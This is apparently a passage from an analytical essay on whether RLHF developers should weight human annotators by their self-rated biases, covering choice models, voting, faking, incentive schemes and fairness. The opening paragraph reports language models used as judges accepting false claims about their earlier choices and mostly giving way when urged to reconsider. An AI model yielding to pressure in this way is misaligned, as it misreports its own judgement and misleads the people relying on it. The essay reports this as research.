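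Replacing human annotators with language models would not avoid the problem. Wu had fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judge 200 pairs and then calmly told them that they had preferred the other response. Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. However, the models' earlier answers were still in their context. When those answers gave a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate test, Wu correctly stated each model's choice but urged it to reconsider. The thirteen models with valid results gave way at a median rate of 91.4%.

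For human annotators, the timing of the question also matters. Eleven of Wu's participants reported at least one swap as it happened. Another nine reported none at the time but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. A developer who relied only on comments made during the task would have concluded that these nine had noticed nothing. From the questionnaire alone, the developer might have expected them to object to the swaps.

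## How would a self-rating become a weight, and how much would it change?

A developer could exclude the annotators who report the most bias, reduce the penalty for mispredicting their labels, or train the reward model on the assumption that their choices follow quality less closely. The developer could also treat the self-rating as a first guess at the direction and size of an annotator's bias, and revise that guess as the annotator makes more choices. Only this last method can correct a bias that all the annotators share. The calculations below use invented numbers, so they show how much difference self-ratings could make if they were informative, not whether they are.

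### Four ways to use the answer

Let s_a be annotator a's self-rating for length bias, from 1 to 7, and w_a the annotator's weight. The simplest rule is a cut-off:

w_a = 1 if s_a ≤ c, and 0 otherwise

Suppose Ana rates her length bias at 5 and Ben rates his at 3. With c = 4, Ben keeps all his labels and Ana loses all of hers.

A gentler rule keeps every label but multiplies its penalty in training:

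penalty = w_a × (−ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice)

The developer has to choose how w_a falls as the self-rating rises. With w_a = (8 − s_a)/7, Ana's weight is 0.43 and Ben's is 0.71, so a penalty that would be 0.97 without weighting becomes 0.42 for Ana's label and 0.69 for Ben's. But the questionnaire gives the developer no basis for assigning a self-rating of 5 a weight of 0.43 rather than 0.9. Existing methods that weight annotators usually avoid this problem by basing the weights on the labels. For instance, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and the true preferences together from conflicting labels, then uses the reliability to weight the training signal.

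The third option changes the choice model itself, by giving each annotator a rationality parameter that falls with the self-rating:

β_a = β_0 × e^(−k × s_a)

β_0 sets the overall level and k sets how fast β falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's statistical problems, describes giving each annotator their own β as a common way to model differences between annotators. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves that developers can also estimate β from annotators' choices. If two annotators judge the same pair many times, one might pick the better response 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their β values would then be in the ratio ln(0.9/0.1) to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 5.4 to 1. To find the values themselves, developers would need to know how much better that response is.

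Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, come closest to basing β on what annotators report. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored model responses and answered questions about themselves. They turned the scores into 42,306 pairwise choices and made β a weighted sum of eleven characteristics, including age, education, fluency in English and familiarity with language models. Training alternated between adjusting the quality scores and the weights in that sum. People who were somewhat familiar with language models had a β about 0.20 higher than the baseline group's, and people unsure whether they had ever used one directly had a β about 0.08 lower.

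This approach estimates from data how much a self-report should count, which is much better than guessing a formula. But the reported intervals (e.g. 0.196 to 0.210 for familiarity) are probably too narrow, because the method treats the choices as independent even though each person made about 28. A group also counts as more "rational" when its choices agree more with quality scores learned from everyone's choices. If most people in the dataset favoured long answers, a group that favoured them too would look more rational.

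The fourth option uses the choice model with the added bias term γ_a, the annotator's pull towards longer responses. The self-rating supplies a prior for γ_a, meaning a range of plausible values before the annotator has judged anything:

γ_a ~ Normal(m + b × (s_a − average self-rating), v)

The average bias is m, b is how much γ rises with each point of self-rating, and v is the variance that self-ratings leave unexplained. The developer would estimate all three from a group of annotators who have answered the questionnaire and judged probe pairs. Each annotator's own choices on probe pairs then revise the prediction:

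revised γ_a = ω × (estimate from her choices) + (1 − ω) × (prediction from her self-rating)

ω = v / (v + error variance of the estimate from her choices)

Suppose that γ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across annotators, and that self-ratings correlate 0.3 with it. An annotator who rates herself one standard deviation above average has a predicted γ of 0.89, with v = 0.082. She then picks the longer response in 22 of 40 probe pairs, which gives an estimate of 0.20 with an error variance of 0.101. So ω is 0.45 and her revised γ is 0.58. If the developer had ignored her self-rating and started from the group mean, her revised γ would have been 0.52. On a pair of equal quality, she would be expected to pick the longer response 64% of the time with the self-rating included and 63% without it.

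Unlike the other three options, this one does little damage if self-ratings turn out to be useless, because the estimate of b is then near zero and every annotator starts from the group mean.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses the same formula for ω with PRISM, but pulls each person's estimates towards the population mean rather than a self-report. It estimates how high each of 1,394 raters scores in general (the offset) and how steeply their scores rise with the reward model's (the slope). This reduced the error in predicting held-out scores by 8.6% compared with using one adjustment for everybody. Individual estimates without the pull towards the mean reduced it by 7.0%. The method began to help once a person had given about five ratings. At around three, it did worse than ignoring individual differences.

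The offset cancels out when one person compares two responses, so it is not a bias in the sense needed here. Raj's method almost never changes which response scores higher. More relevantly, he tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English could stand in for the individual estimates. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. A self-rating that explained 1.8% of the variation in γ would have a validity of 0.13.

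### Why a lower weight does not correct a bias

Exclusion, smaller penalties and a lower β all make an annotator's labels count less. None of them tells the reward model which way the labels lean. To see the consequence, return to the earlier example, in which a short response A is better than a long response B by 0.4 units, β is 1, and annotators with a length bias have a γ of 0.8. With unlimited labels on the pair, the reward model would learn these score differences in favour of A:

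| | Half the annotators are biased, and only they report it | All are equally biased, and half report it |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Excluding those who report bias | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Halving their penalties | 0.13 | −0.40 |
| Halving their β | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| Including each annotator's true γ in the model | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two gentler rules recover only part of what exclusion recovers when some annotators are biased, but when all of them are, lowering β is worse than not weighting at all. With a low β, the reward model treats an annotator's choices as understating differences in quality. If she picks the worse, longer response 60% of the time, the model therefore assigns that response a larger advantage than it would with β = 1.

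Horter and colleagues found the same problem with simulated labels. They trained models on questions where the labels favoured a biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. They tried fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1.0, and also a random β for each question. On the larger of their two datasets, all of these models answered correctly only about 2% of the time, down from 42% before this training. Results were better when a language model looked for bias in each chosen answer and set that label's β accordingly. A fixed β was bound to fail because it only rescales the scores. The random β is a more informative comparison for self-ratings, because it corresponds to weights unrelated to who is biased.

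Lowering an annotator's weight also reduces the influence of her most useful labels. Consider an annotator with a β of 1 and a γ of 0.8, judging pairs in which one response is better by 0.4. She picks the shorter response 40% of the time when it is better and 23% of the time when it is worse, a ratio of 1.7. She picks the longer response 77% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse, a ratio of 1.3. For an otherwise identical annotator with no length bias, both ratios are 1.5. So when someone who likes long answers chooses the short one, her label is better evidence than an unbiased colleague's, and a single weight per annotator can't account for that.

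The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* can in principle describe an annotator's length bias, because it keeps separate error rates for each true preference. But if the two options are labelled "first" and "second", those rates describe order bias, so the developer would have to relabel the options "longer" and "shorter".

A single β has a similar limit because an annotator keeps the same β in every context, as *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) acknowledges of its own model. Liu and colleagues allow β to be negative for annotators who tend to choose the worse response, but a negative β would be wrong for someone with a length bias. She often chooses badly when the better response is short but well when it is long, and a negative β would reverse her good judgements along with the bad ones.

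If the model includes γ_a, the developer can't estimate the average bias from ordinary labels. Suppose β is 1, and the developer adds 0.5 to the quality score of every long response and subtracts 0.5 from every annotator's γ. The model then predicts the same choices as before. The developer can therefore learn from ordinary labels that Ana favors long answers more than Ben does, but not how much of their shared preference is bias and how much is due to the long answers being better. Self-ratings don't settle this either, so the developer needs probe pairs of equal quality. A test whose longer responses are slightly worse may be good enough for ranking annotators, but it makes the estimate of m too low.

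Order bias doesn't have this problem. Randomising the order separates it from quality, so ordinary labels are enough to estimate its average.

### Three annotators and one vote

Weights are most useful when annotators make independent errors and differ a lot in accuracy. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain that the log-odds weights described earlier, ln(p_a / (1 − p_a)), give the most accurate vote when the probability p_a that each annotator is right is known, errors are independent, and either answer is equally likely to be correct beforehand. They consider only the independence assumption truly restrictive, and a bias that annotators share violates it.

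Take three annotators who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. An equal vote is right if at least two of them are, which happens with probability

0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792

The optimal weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The best annotator outweighs the other two together, so the vote always follows her and is right 90% of the time. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same accuracy for this case. If one of the weaker annotators wrongly reports that he is hardly biased, and a developer trusts him alone, accuracy falls to 60%.

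The gain of about 11 percentage points is therefore smaller than the possible loss of 19. Following one randomly chosen annotator would give the right answer 70% of the time, well below the equal vote. To beat the equal vote, the self-ratings would have to identify the best of the three annotators at least 64% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. If self-ratings are normally distributed with the same spread among strong and weak annotators, that requires a correlation of about 0.43 between self-rating and accuracy. Psychologists mostly found correlations of 0 to about 0.2 between claims about bias and performance.

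Small errors in the weights often do no harm. If the developer is right about the two weaker annotators, any accuracy estimate above about 69% for the best one still lets her outvote them both. Bai and colleagues show that, typically, as an estimate drifts from the truth, accuracy stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly. In one of their examples, the decision maker believes the three are right 80%, 60% and 80% of the time, when the true rates are 60%, 60% and 90%. The weighted vote then gives the same results as an equal vote, so accuracy is back at 79.2%.

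For the same reason, weights that are close to one another make no difference here. With three votes and two options, weights of 1.5, 1 and 1 always give the same result as equal weights. A developer who knew that self-ratings had low validity would choose weights this close, so with only a few labels on each pair, weighting the votes would not be worthwhile. If he averages scores instead of counting votes, small differences in weight do shift the result, but only slightly.

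Bai and colleagues also prove that if imperfect estimates are right on average, the vote will be as accurate as the decision maker expects, and not much less accurate than it would be with perfect knowledge. Self-ratings may not meet this condition, since most people claim to be less biased than average. A developer could correct the general tendency with probe pairs, but would still overestimate some individuals' reliability. In the numerical examples, overestimating someone's reliability seems to do more damage than underestimating it, perhaps because people with high weights decide more votes.

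Overestimates of accuracy are especially harmful with log-odds weights. An annotator who gets five out of five test items right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, even though someone who is right 75% of the time would get that score on about one test in four. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) therefore suggests a linear weight when competence has to be estimated from few tasks, and Berend and Kontorovich analyse a similar rule, p_a − 0.5. For the three annotators above, this rule gives weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the best one still outvotes the other two. No weight can exceed 0.5, which limits how much influence anyone can gain through luck or an overconfident self-report.

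### When all the annotators lean the same way

The voting example assumed that one annotator was much better than the rest. Suppose instead that all of them feel the pull of length to differing degrees, so that γ is normally distributed with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The developer keeps the half with the lowest self-ratings. The lower half of a normal distribution lies on average 0.80 standard deviations below the mean, so this lowers the average γ by

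0.80 × 0.3 × validity = 0.24 × validity

Validity here is the correlation between self-ratings and true γ. The earlier 40-pair test measures γ with some error, so an observed correlation of 0.20 between self-ratings and test scores would correspond to a validity of about 0.30.

| Validity | Average γ of the half that remain | How often they pick the longer of two equal responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 69% |
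| 0.1 | 0.78 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 64% |

Even if annotators knew their own bias perfectly, excluding the half with the highest self-ratings would leave 70% of the average bias in place. A stricter cut-off would still leave some bias, because fewer than one annotator in 200 in this population has no bias towards length. Keeping only the tenth of annotators with the lowest self-ratings brings the average γ down to 0.64 at a validity of 0.3, and to 0.27 at a validity of 1.

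The result depends on how the average bias compares with the spread. If γ had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, keeping the better half at a validity of 0.3 would lower the mean to about 0.06, removing most of the average bias. At a validity of 1, the mean would overshoot to −0.28, because the developer would be selecting the people who dislike long answers most. Without data on the spread, we can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

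These figures come from averaging the γ coefficients and then converting the average into a percentage. A reward model learns from pooled choices, which gives slightly different numbers, but the difference is too small to matter here.

### What the discarded labels cost

Excluding half the annotators also discards about half the labels, which makes every estimate noisier. Standard errors rise by about 41%.

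Suppose that we use n labels to estimate how much better one response is than another, and that annotators split about 60 to 40. Each label then has an error variance of 1/(0.6 × 0.4) = 4.17, so halving the number of labels adds 4.17/n to the error variance of the estimate. It also reduces the squared bias from 0.64 to 0.60 at a validity of 0.1, to 0.53 at 0.3 and to 0.31 at 1. Halving the number of labels therefore reduces the mean squared error only if n exceeds about 110 at a validity of 0.1, 38 at 0.3 and 13 at 1.

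Preference datasets typically have one to five labels per pair, so exclusion would never be worthwhile if each pair were treated separately. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that a developer would need 28 to 97 labels on a single pair, depending on the confidence required, to estimate within 10 percentage points how often people prefer one response, when the true figure is between 30% and 70%. They call that workload unacceptable.

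But a reward model pools information across pairs. Tens of thousands of labels may affect how much it rewards length in general, so even a small reduction in bias could justify losing half the data. Far fewer labels affect how it judges answers about, say, maritime law, and losing half of those would make its judgments there worse while barely changing the bias.

Discarding data can help when the criterion is informative. Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on a full dataset, ranked the pairs by how far apart it scored the two responses, and trained again on the pairs with the largest differences. With three open models, the gain from cleaner data could match or exceed the loss from having less of it. To check the criterion, they had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest score differences, more than half got the same verdict all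 twelve times. However, this criterion selects clear-cut pairs, not unbiased annotators. If the first reward model had already learned to score longer answers higher, a padded answer paired with a concise one would look clear-cut.

Labels from less reliable annotators can also be useful. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes simulations with 21 annotators whose β ranged from 0 to 4, in which always asking the most rational one was not the best way to learn the quality scores. An annotator with a β of 4 picks the better response 98% of the time when it is better by one unit and almost 100% of the time when it is better by two, so her choices show little about how much better it is. With a β of 1, the figures are 73% and 88%. The best strategy was to ask the most rational annotators first, to learn which response is better, and then less rational ones, to learn by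 how much. This works only if the developer knows each annotator's β and the errors are random noise, because an unknown bias would distort the percentages that the method relies on.

Gradual weights give part of the benefit of exclusion with a smaller loss of precision. If each additional standard deviation of self-rating cuts an annotator's weight by a third, the average γ falls by 0.12 × validity, half as much as under exclusion. At a validity of 0.3, it falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The loss of precision is about the same as from discarding 15% of the labels, rather than the 50% discarded under exclusion.

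### How many probe pairs is a self-rating worth?

A self-rating can also be compared with testing the annotator directly. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) presents a method for combining crowd labels in which the prior for each worker is equivalent to assuming that the worker has already labelled a certain number of items and got some of them wrong. A self-rating used as a prior on γ_a can similarly be expressed as the number of probe pairs that the annotator no longer has to judge.

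Before any information about an individual, the variance of γ is 0.3² = 0.09. A self-rating with validity r reduces it to 0.09 × (1 − r²). Statisticians measure information by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so the self-rating adds

1 / (0.09 × (1 − r²)) − 1 / 0.09 = r² / (0.09 × (1 − r²))

For an annotator who picks the longer response about 70% of the time, one probe pair has an error variance of 1/(0.7 × 0.3) = 4.76 and so adds a precision of 1/4.76. Dividing one by the other gives the value of a self-rating in probe pairs:

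r² × 4.76 / (0.09 × (1 − r²))

| Validity | Probe pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 17.6 |

If the validity is 0.2, the developer learns as much from an annotator's self-rating as from watching the annotator judge two probe pairs. Reading a description of a bias and giving a rating takes perhaps half a minute, less than judging two pairs of model responses, so the question could still be worth asking. But the developer can't know that the validity is 0.2 without a study in which a few hundred annotators both rate themselves and judge probe pairs, and after that study he will have the probe pairs and the means to use them.

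The value of a self-rating also depends on how much annotators' biases differ. With a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.3, a self-rating is worth a quarter as many probe pairs, because each pair reveals more about an annotator's bias. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is worth nine times as many as at 0.3, but the biases differ so little that there is hardly anything to learn.

All this assumes that γ and the self-ratings are normally distributed and linearly related, and that annotators answer as honestly when their answers affect their weight as when they don't. Raj's results give reason to doubt the first assumption. His method includes a formula that also assumes normal distributions and uses a short pilot to predict how much individual adjustment will help. On four datasets of numerical ratings, the formula was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. But on MultiPref, a dataset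 of ordinal preferences that is much closer to preference labels than numerical ratings are, it predicted an improvement of 18% when the real one was 0.5%.

A more basic reason to doubt that individual self-ratings would help, even in a model that corrects for direction, is that the developer can remove most of the bias using only the annotators' average γ. If 100 annotators judge just ten probe pairs each, the developer can estimate that average with a standard error of about 0.08. Entering it for everyone in the choice model removes nearly all of the shared pull of 0.8, whereas excluding half the annotators on the basis of perfect self-ratings removes 0.24. Each person's deviation from the average remains, but deviations in opposite directions largely cancel. If 40 annotators supply equal numbers of labels, their average deviation has a standard deviation of only 0.3/√40, or about 0.05.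 Individual values of γ would matter more on a project where two or three people supply most of the labels, but a developer could most easily test those people at length.

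## What side effects would such weighting have?

Some annotators would understate their bias, because they would lose influence, and possibly work or pay, by rating themselves as highly biased. Most people in the studies of self-assessed bias had nothing to lose by answering honestly. Weighting could also shift influence between equally biased groups of annotators if one group admits its bias more readily.

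### Answers with consequences

Employers and universities use personality tests to select people, so applicants have a reason to make themselves look good. In *Testing personality in student selection*, Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025) compared the answers 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria gave in a voluntary study and then in the admission exam. Average scores rose on all five traits. Emotional stability rose most, from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, and agreeableness least, from 4.07 to 4.18.

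If everyone shades their answers by the same amount, this need not harm the weighting, because their ranking stays the same. The ranking changes when some people shade their answers more than others, and Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025) warn in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* that this alters which applicants get selected.

The Austrian results suggest that the reshuffling can be modest. The published means, standard deviations and test statistic imply that emotional stability scores on the two occasions correlated at about 0.65. Given the reliability of the questions, we would expect only about 0.72 if nobody had faked. However, the applicants took the voluntary study while registering for the exam, so some may already have been describing themselves too favourably.

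Self-ratings of bias have less information to lose to distortion, because they probably carry little. Suppose their validity is 0.3 when nothing depends on them, and weighting leads annotators to lower their ratings by amounts that are unrelated to their bias and vary as much as the honest ratings do. Validity then falls to 0.3/√2, or 0.21, and a self-rating provides as much information as about two and a half probe pairs instead of five. If the most biased annotators lower their ratings most, the ratings could even correlate negatively with bias.

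Scopelliti and colleagues found that their 14-item scale measures something distinct from personality traits related to self-presentation. This is reassuring about answers given in research, but it doesn't show how the same people would answer if their income depended on their answers.

Annotators may also want influence for its own sake. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their labels. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single annotator who misreports preferences to steer the final model can, in the worst case, ruin the result of an existing training method. They also prove that any method that makes honesty every annotator's best choice can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction,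 where k is the number of annotators.

Under extra assumptions, estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking the median can nearly avoid this trade-off. Suppose three annotators value some feature of a response at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the third exaggerates by labeling as if her value were 3, the mean rises from 0.4 to 1.1, but the median stays at 0.2.

Weighting by self-ratings would remove this protection. Under the rule that gives a self-rating of s a weight of (8 − s)/7, the first two annotators each have a weight of 0.43 if they honestly rate themselves 5. If the third claims a 1, her weight is 1, which is more than theirs combined, so the weighted median becomes her own 0.9, even though she has reported all her preferences truthfully.

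### Secrecy, warnings and corrections

The simplest remedy is not to tell annotators what the questions are for. A developer can apply the weights while training the reward model, where annotators won't see them. But people who answer a questionnaire when they apply for a job will probably suspect that it counts. They may also learn its purpose from public forums where annotators discuss their work.

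The main objection to secrecy is that it deceives workers. A developer who tells annotators that their answers have no consequences and then uses them to allocate work is lying to them. Saying nothing about this use is less serious, but it still prevents annotators from refusing to answer or challenging the result. Secret weighting is harder to justify than hiding test questions among ordinary ones, which developers routinely do because annotators would otherwise take care only over the test. Workers generally know that someone may check their work, but they don't expect a candid remark about themselves to count against them.

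A more honest version would tell annotators that their answers may affect how much their labels count, but never their pay or their chance of getting work. If they believe this, they have no financial reason to lie, though those who want to influence the model still have a reason to.

The developer could also warn annotators against faking their self-ratings. *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* (Feeney, Goffin and colleagues, 2023) reports that warnings can reduce faking on personality tests by up to 50%, but can also make applicants feel negatively about the test. A warning that the developer will check self-ratings is honest only if he has something to check them against.

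Statistical correction looks less promising. Seitz and colleagues fitted a model to the answers of 3,046 job applicants to estimate how much each person faked and adjust their scores. The model relies on the best-looking answer varying from question to question. For example, the highest rating looks best for "I am well-organized", but a middle rating can look best for "I am talkative". On questions about bias, a low rating probably looks best almost always, so the model would have trouble distinguishing an annotator who fakes from one who has little bias.

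### Paying for accurate predictions

A developer can remove the financial motive to claim low bias by paying annotators for accuracy instead. Each annotator predicts how many times she will choose the longer response in 20 probe pairs, then judges the pairs. Her payment depends on how close the prediction was:

payment = $10 − $0.10 × (prediction − actual count)²

Compare this with a scheme that rewards a claim of low bias by paying $10 for a prediction of 10 and $1 less for each choice above that. An annotator who picks the longer response 70% of the time, and knows it, can expect these payments:

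| Her prediction | Reward for claiming low bias | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.00 | $7.98 |
| 12 | $8.00 | $9.18 |
| 14 | $6.00 | $9.58 |
| 16 | $4.00 | $9.18 |

The first scheme pays her most if she denies her bias, while the second pays her most if she predicts 14, the count she expects. She still loses 42 cents on average under the second scheme, because her actual count varies by chance. An annotator with no length bias who correctly predicts 10 can expect $9.50, so being unbiased brings no advantage and neither annotator has a reason to pretend.

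This holds only if nothing else depends on the prediction. Suppose a lower prediction also gives the annotator's labels more weight, and she values each point she takes off her prediction at 20 cents. Her best prediction is then 13 instead of 14. At 80 cents a point, it is 10, which amounts to claiming she has no bias.

She can also cheat by changing her choices. If she recognises the probe pairs, she can predict 10, pick the longer response in exactly half of them, and collect the full $10 while appearing unbiased, so the pairs need to look like ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of hidden check on 90 annotators. One kind contained an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option", and the other was an ordinary preference pair with a clear answer. Failing the ordinary-looking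 questions was a better sign that an annotator's other labels were poor.

The same researchers show why a pass mark would be a bad alternative. In their model, an annotator who receives a bonus for passing a test reduces her effort until she is just good enough to pass, and a longer test lets her safely get closer to the mark. The payment formula above avoids this because it has no pass mark.

A larger drawback is that paying for accuracy requires the behavioural test that self-ratings were meant to replace. The developer could reduce the cost by testing a random tenth of the annotators, after everyone has made a prediction, and making the penalty for errors ten times as large. The average incentive would be the same, but a prediction that missed by four would cost the annotator $16, more than the whole payment, so the developer would have to raise the basic payment or accept a weaker incentive.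 Testing 100 annotators is also already enough to correct most of the shared bias without self-ratings.

### Can a scoring rule replace the test?

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

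score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / share predicted)

The predicted share is the average of everyone's predictions, and people earn a further reward for predicting well. Suppose 40% of annotators answer yes to "Do long answers sway you?", but the average prediction was 25%. Then "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

The method works because people treat their own reactions as evidence about other people's. An annotator who feels drawn to longer responses will think this bias is more common than an annotator who doesn't. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people will say "yes", so she expects "yes" to score higher. By the same reasoning, someone who doesn't feel the bias expects "no" to score higher. Prelec proves that honest answers maximise the expected score, even for people who believe they are in the minority, provided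 that everyone else answers honestly too.

The bias blind spot could interfere with this by making annotators overestimate how many colleagues will say yes. If they predict that only half will say no, and 70% do, "no" scores 0.34 and "yes" scores −0.51. The rule would then reward people for denying bias. This would happen only if annotators expect others to admit their biases, which they may not expect. A pilot could easily test this.

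Even if the method works as intended, it rewards honesty rather than self-knowledge, so an annotator who is sincerely wrong about her bias can still score well. The method also depends on her valuing the score more than whatever she gains by appearing unbiased.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses truth serums as a tool for human feedback, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical. Lehmann (2024), reviewing such mechanisms, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. The accuracy payment has an advantage here because a developer can explain it in one sentence, "the closer your guess, the more you earn", while annotators would have to trust that the truth serum rewards honesty.

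### Who would lose influence?

Suppose that everyone answers honestly. Weighting could still favour some groups over others, because people differ in how critically they see themselves.

Zvereva and Kozlov (2021), in *Biases in ecological research*, asked 301 ecologists how strongly biases affect their own studies and other studies in their field. The gap between the two ratings was twice as large in men as in women, and twice as large in scientists more than 20 years past graduation as in those less than 10 years past it. The effect on their own work was called negligible by 27% of men and 13% of women, and high by 8% of men and 16% of women.

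Zvereva and Kozlov's survey didn't measure anyone's actual bias, so it can't support their conclusion that women in ecology are generally less susceptible to bias than men and that senior scientists are the most prone to it. Women may have been more candid about the same amount of bias, or their work may have been more affected. There is one sign that the senior scientists overrated themselves. They were more likely than early-career scientists to say they knew about biases "very well", but they recognised fewer kinds.

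The gender difference may not carry over to annotators. It disappeared among senior scientists, although only 26 of them were women, and Scopelliti and colleagues reportedly found no gender difference on their own scale. The ecologists who responded were also unusual, since fewer than 40% of those who opened the survey answered the questions about bias. Respondents in richer and poorer countries hardly differed, with 20% and 21% calling their own bias negligible.

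If annotators did answer as these ecologists did, the effect on representation could be large. Take 100 women and 100 men with the same actual bias:

| Rule | Women kept | Men kept | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Exclude those who say "high" | 84 | 92 | 48% |
| Keep only those who say "negligible" | 13 | 27 | 33% |

Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men prefer response A to response B. With everyone included, the vote is tied. Under the strictest rule, A gets about 46.5% of the vote and loses, because men were more willing than women to call their own bias negligible.

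These rules treat annotators' answers as accurate. A developer who treats a large blind spot as the warning sign would instead give less weight to labels from men and senior people. Neither choice is supported by data on how biased the groups actually are.

Attaching consequences to the answers could add to such differences. In the Austrian study, men inflated their emotional stability more than women did, but not the other four traits. Applicants with higher intelligence scores inflated their emotional stability and conscientiousness more than lower-scoring applicants did. These links were weak. Together, all the characteristics the researchers examined explained less than 7% of the variation in faking on any trait.

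A developer could restore each group's share by comparing annotators only with others in the same group. But this requires collecting personal data, and using it to set weights could raise legal problems like those that stopped OpenAI from hiring labelers by demographic group. Comparing annotators only within groups would also hide any real difference in bias between the groups.

### Is the bias an error or a preference?

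Losing influence seems less unfair if the labels are mistakes. Whether they are depends partly on what developers want from annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possible roles. Annotators can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public that helps decide how the model should behave.

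An annotator might prefer the gentler of two replies to a question about a failing business, and admit on the questionnaire that she often likes warm, complimentary responses. If her job is to apply the developers' standards and the developers want bluntness, her choice is an error, and giving it less weight makes sense. Her choice is also an error if she is judging accuracy and the gentle reply hides that the business can't survive.

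If the developer wants to know what the public prefers, the choice of an annotator who admits bias is part of the answer, and discounting it makes the estimate worse. The objection is stronger if annotators have authority. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose members' votes count because of whom they represent, not because they are right. Reducing the annotator's weight would be like giving less of a vote to citizens who admit that they vote on emotion.

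Those who see bias as error can point out that some choices don't express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a reward model should not learn from variation caused by presentation order or surface wording. They would exclude or give less weight to responses from people who had no real opinion. On this view, weighting discounts only choices that an annotator wouldn't want to defend.

The opposing view is that developers too easily call a preference a bias when they don't share it. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. If each applies her own meaning consistently, her labels reflect a real preference, though perhaps not about the quality the developer meant to measure.

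Each position is right about some features. Hardly anyone would defend choosing a response because it came first. Length is less clear, since some people want thorough answers and others mistake padding for thoroughness. Preferences about an answer's warmth or political outlook are often matters of taste or values.

An advantage of self-ratings is that annotators decide for themselves what counts as a fault. An annotator who values long answers for their detail can truthfully say that useless text doesn't sway her and keep her full weight, while one who regrets choosing padded answers can admit it. But the weight applies to all of an annotator's labels, so admitting that padding sways her also reduces her influence over, for example, how the model discusses religion. Adding a bias term to the choice model would correct only for length, but the developer would then decide how much of her liking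 for long answers is a fault.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. A developer could then weight the labels about factual accuracy and count everyone equally on tone or politics. This would require several labels for each pair of responses instead of one.

Coyne also warns against claiming that independent annotators shaped a model when the developers kept most of the control, because this makes the developers look less responsible for the model's behaviour than they are. Secret weights would create that risk, because a company could truthfully report that thousands of people from dozens of countries had judged its model's responses without mentioning that it had given less weight to people who admitted to being biased.

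## What else could the weights rest on?

A developer could instead base the weights on whether annotators give the same answer when asked again, whether they agree with their colleagues, or how they behave while they work. A developer could also score each label instead of each person, ask annotators a different question, or leave every label at full weight and correct the reward model for the feature that causes the bias. Some of these methods cost no more than a questionnaire, but the cheapest ones can't detect a bias that all the annotators share.

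### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Asking an annotator the same question twice requires a record of the first response but no known correct answer. Ghafouri and colleagues, who favour this kind of test, suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

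Twenty repeats give only a rough score. Someone who would agree with herself 75% of the time in the long run could easily score from 55% to 95%.

More seriously, bias can make people more consistent. An annotator who picks the longer of two equally good responses 90% of the time will give the same answer twice on 82% of such pairs. An annotator with no length bias picks each response half the time, so she repeats her answer on only 50%. A developer who weighted these two by consistency would give the biased one more weight. Order bias is an exception if the developer reverses the responses on the repeat, because someone who always picks the first response will then contradict herself every time.

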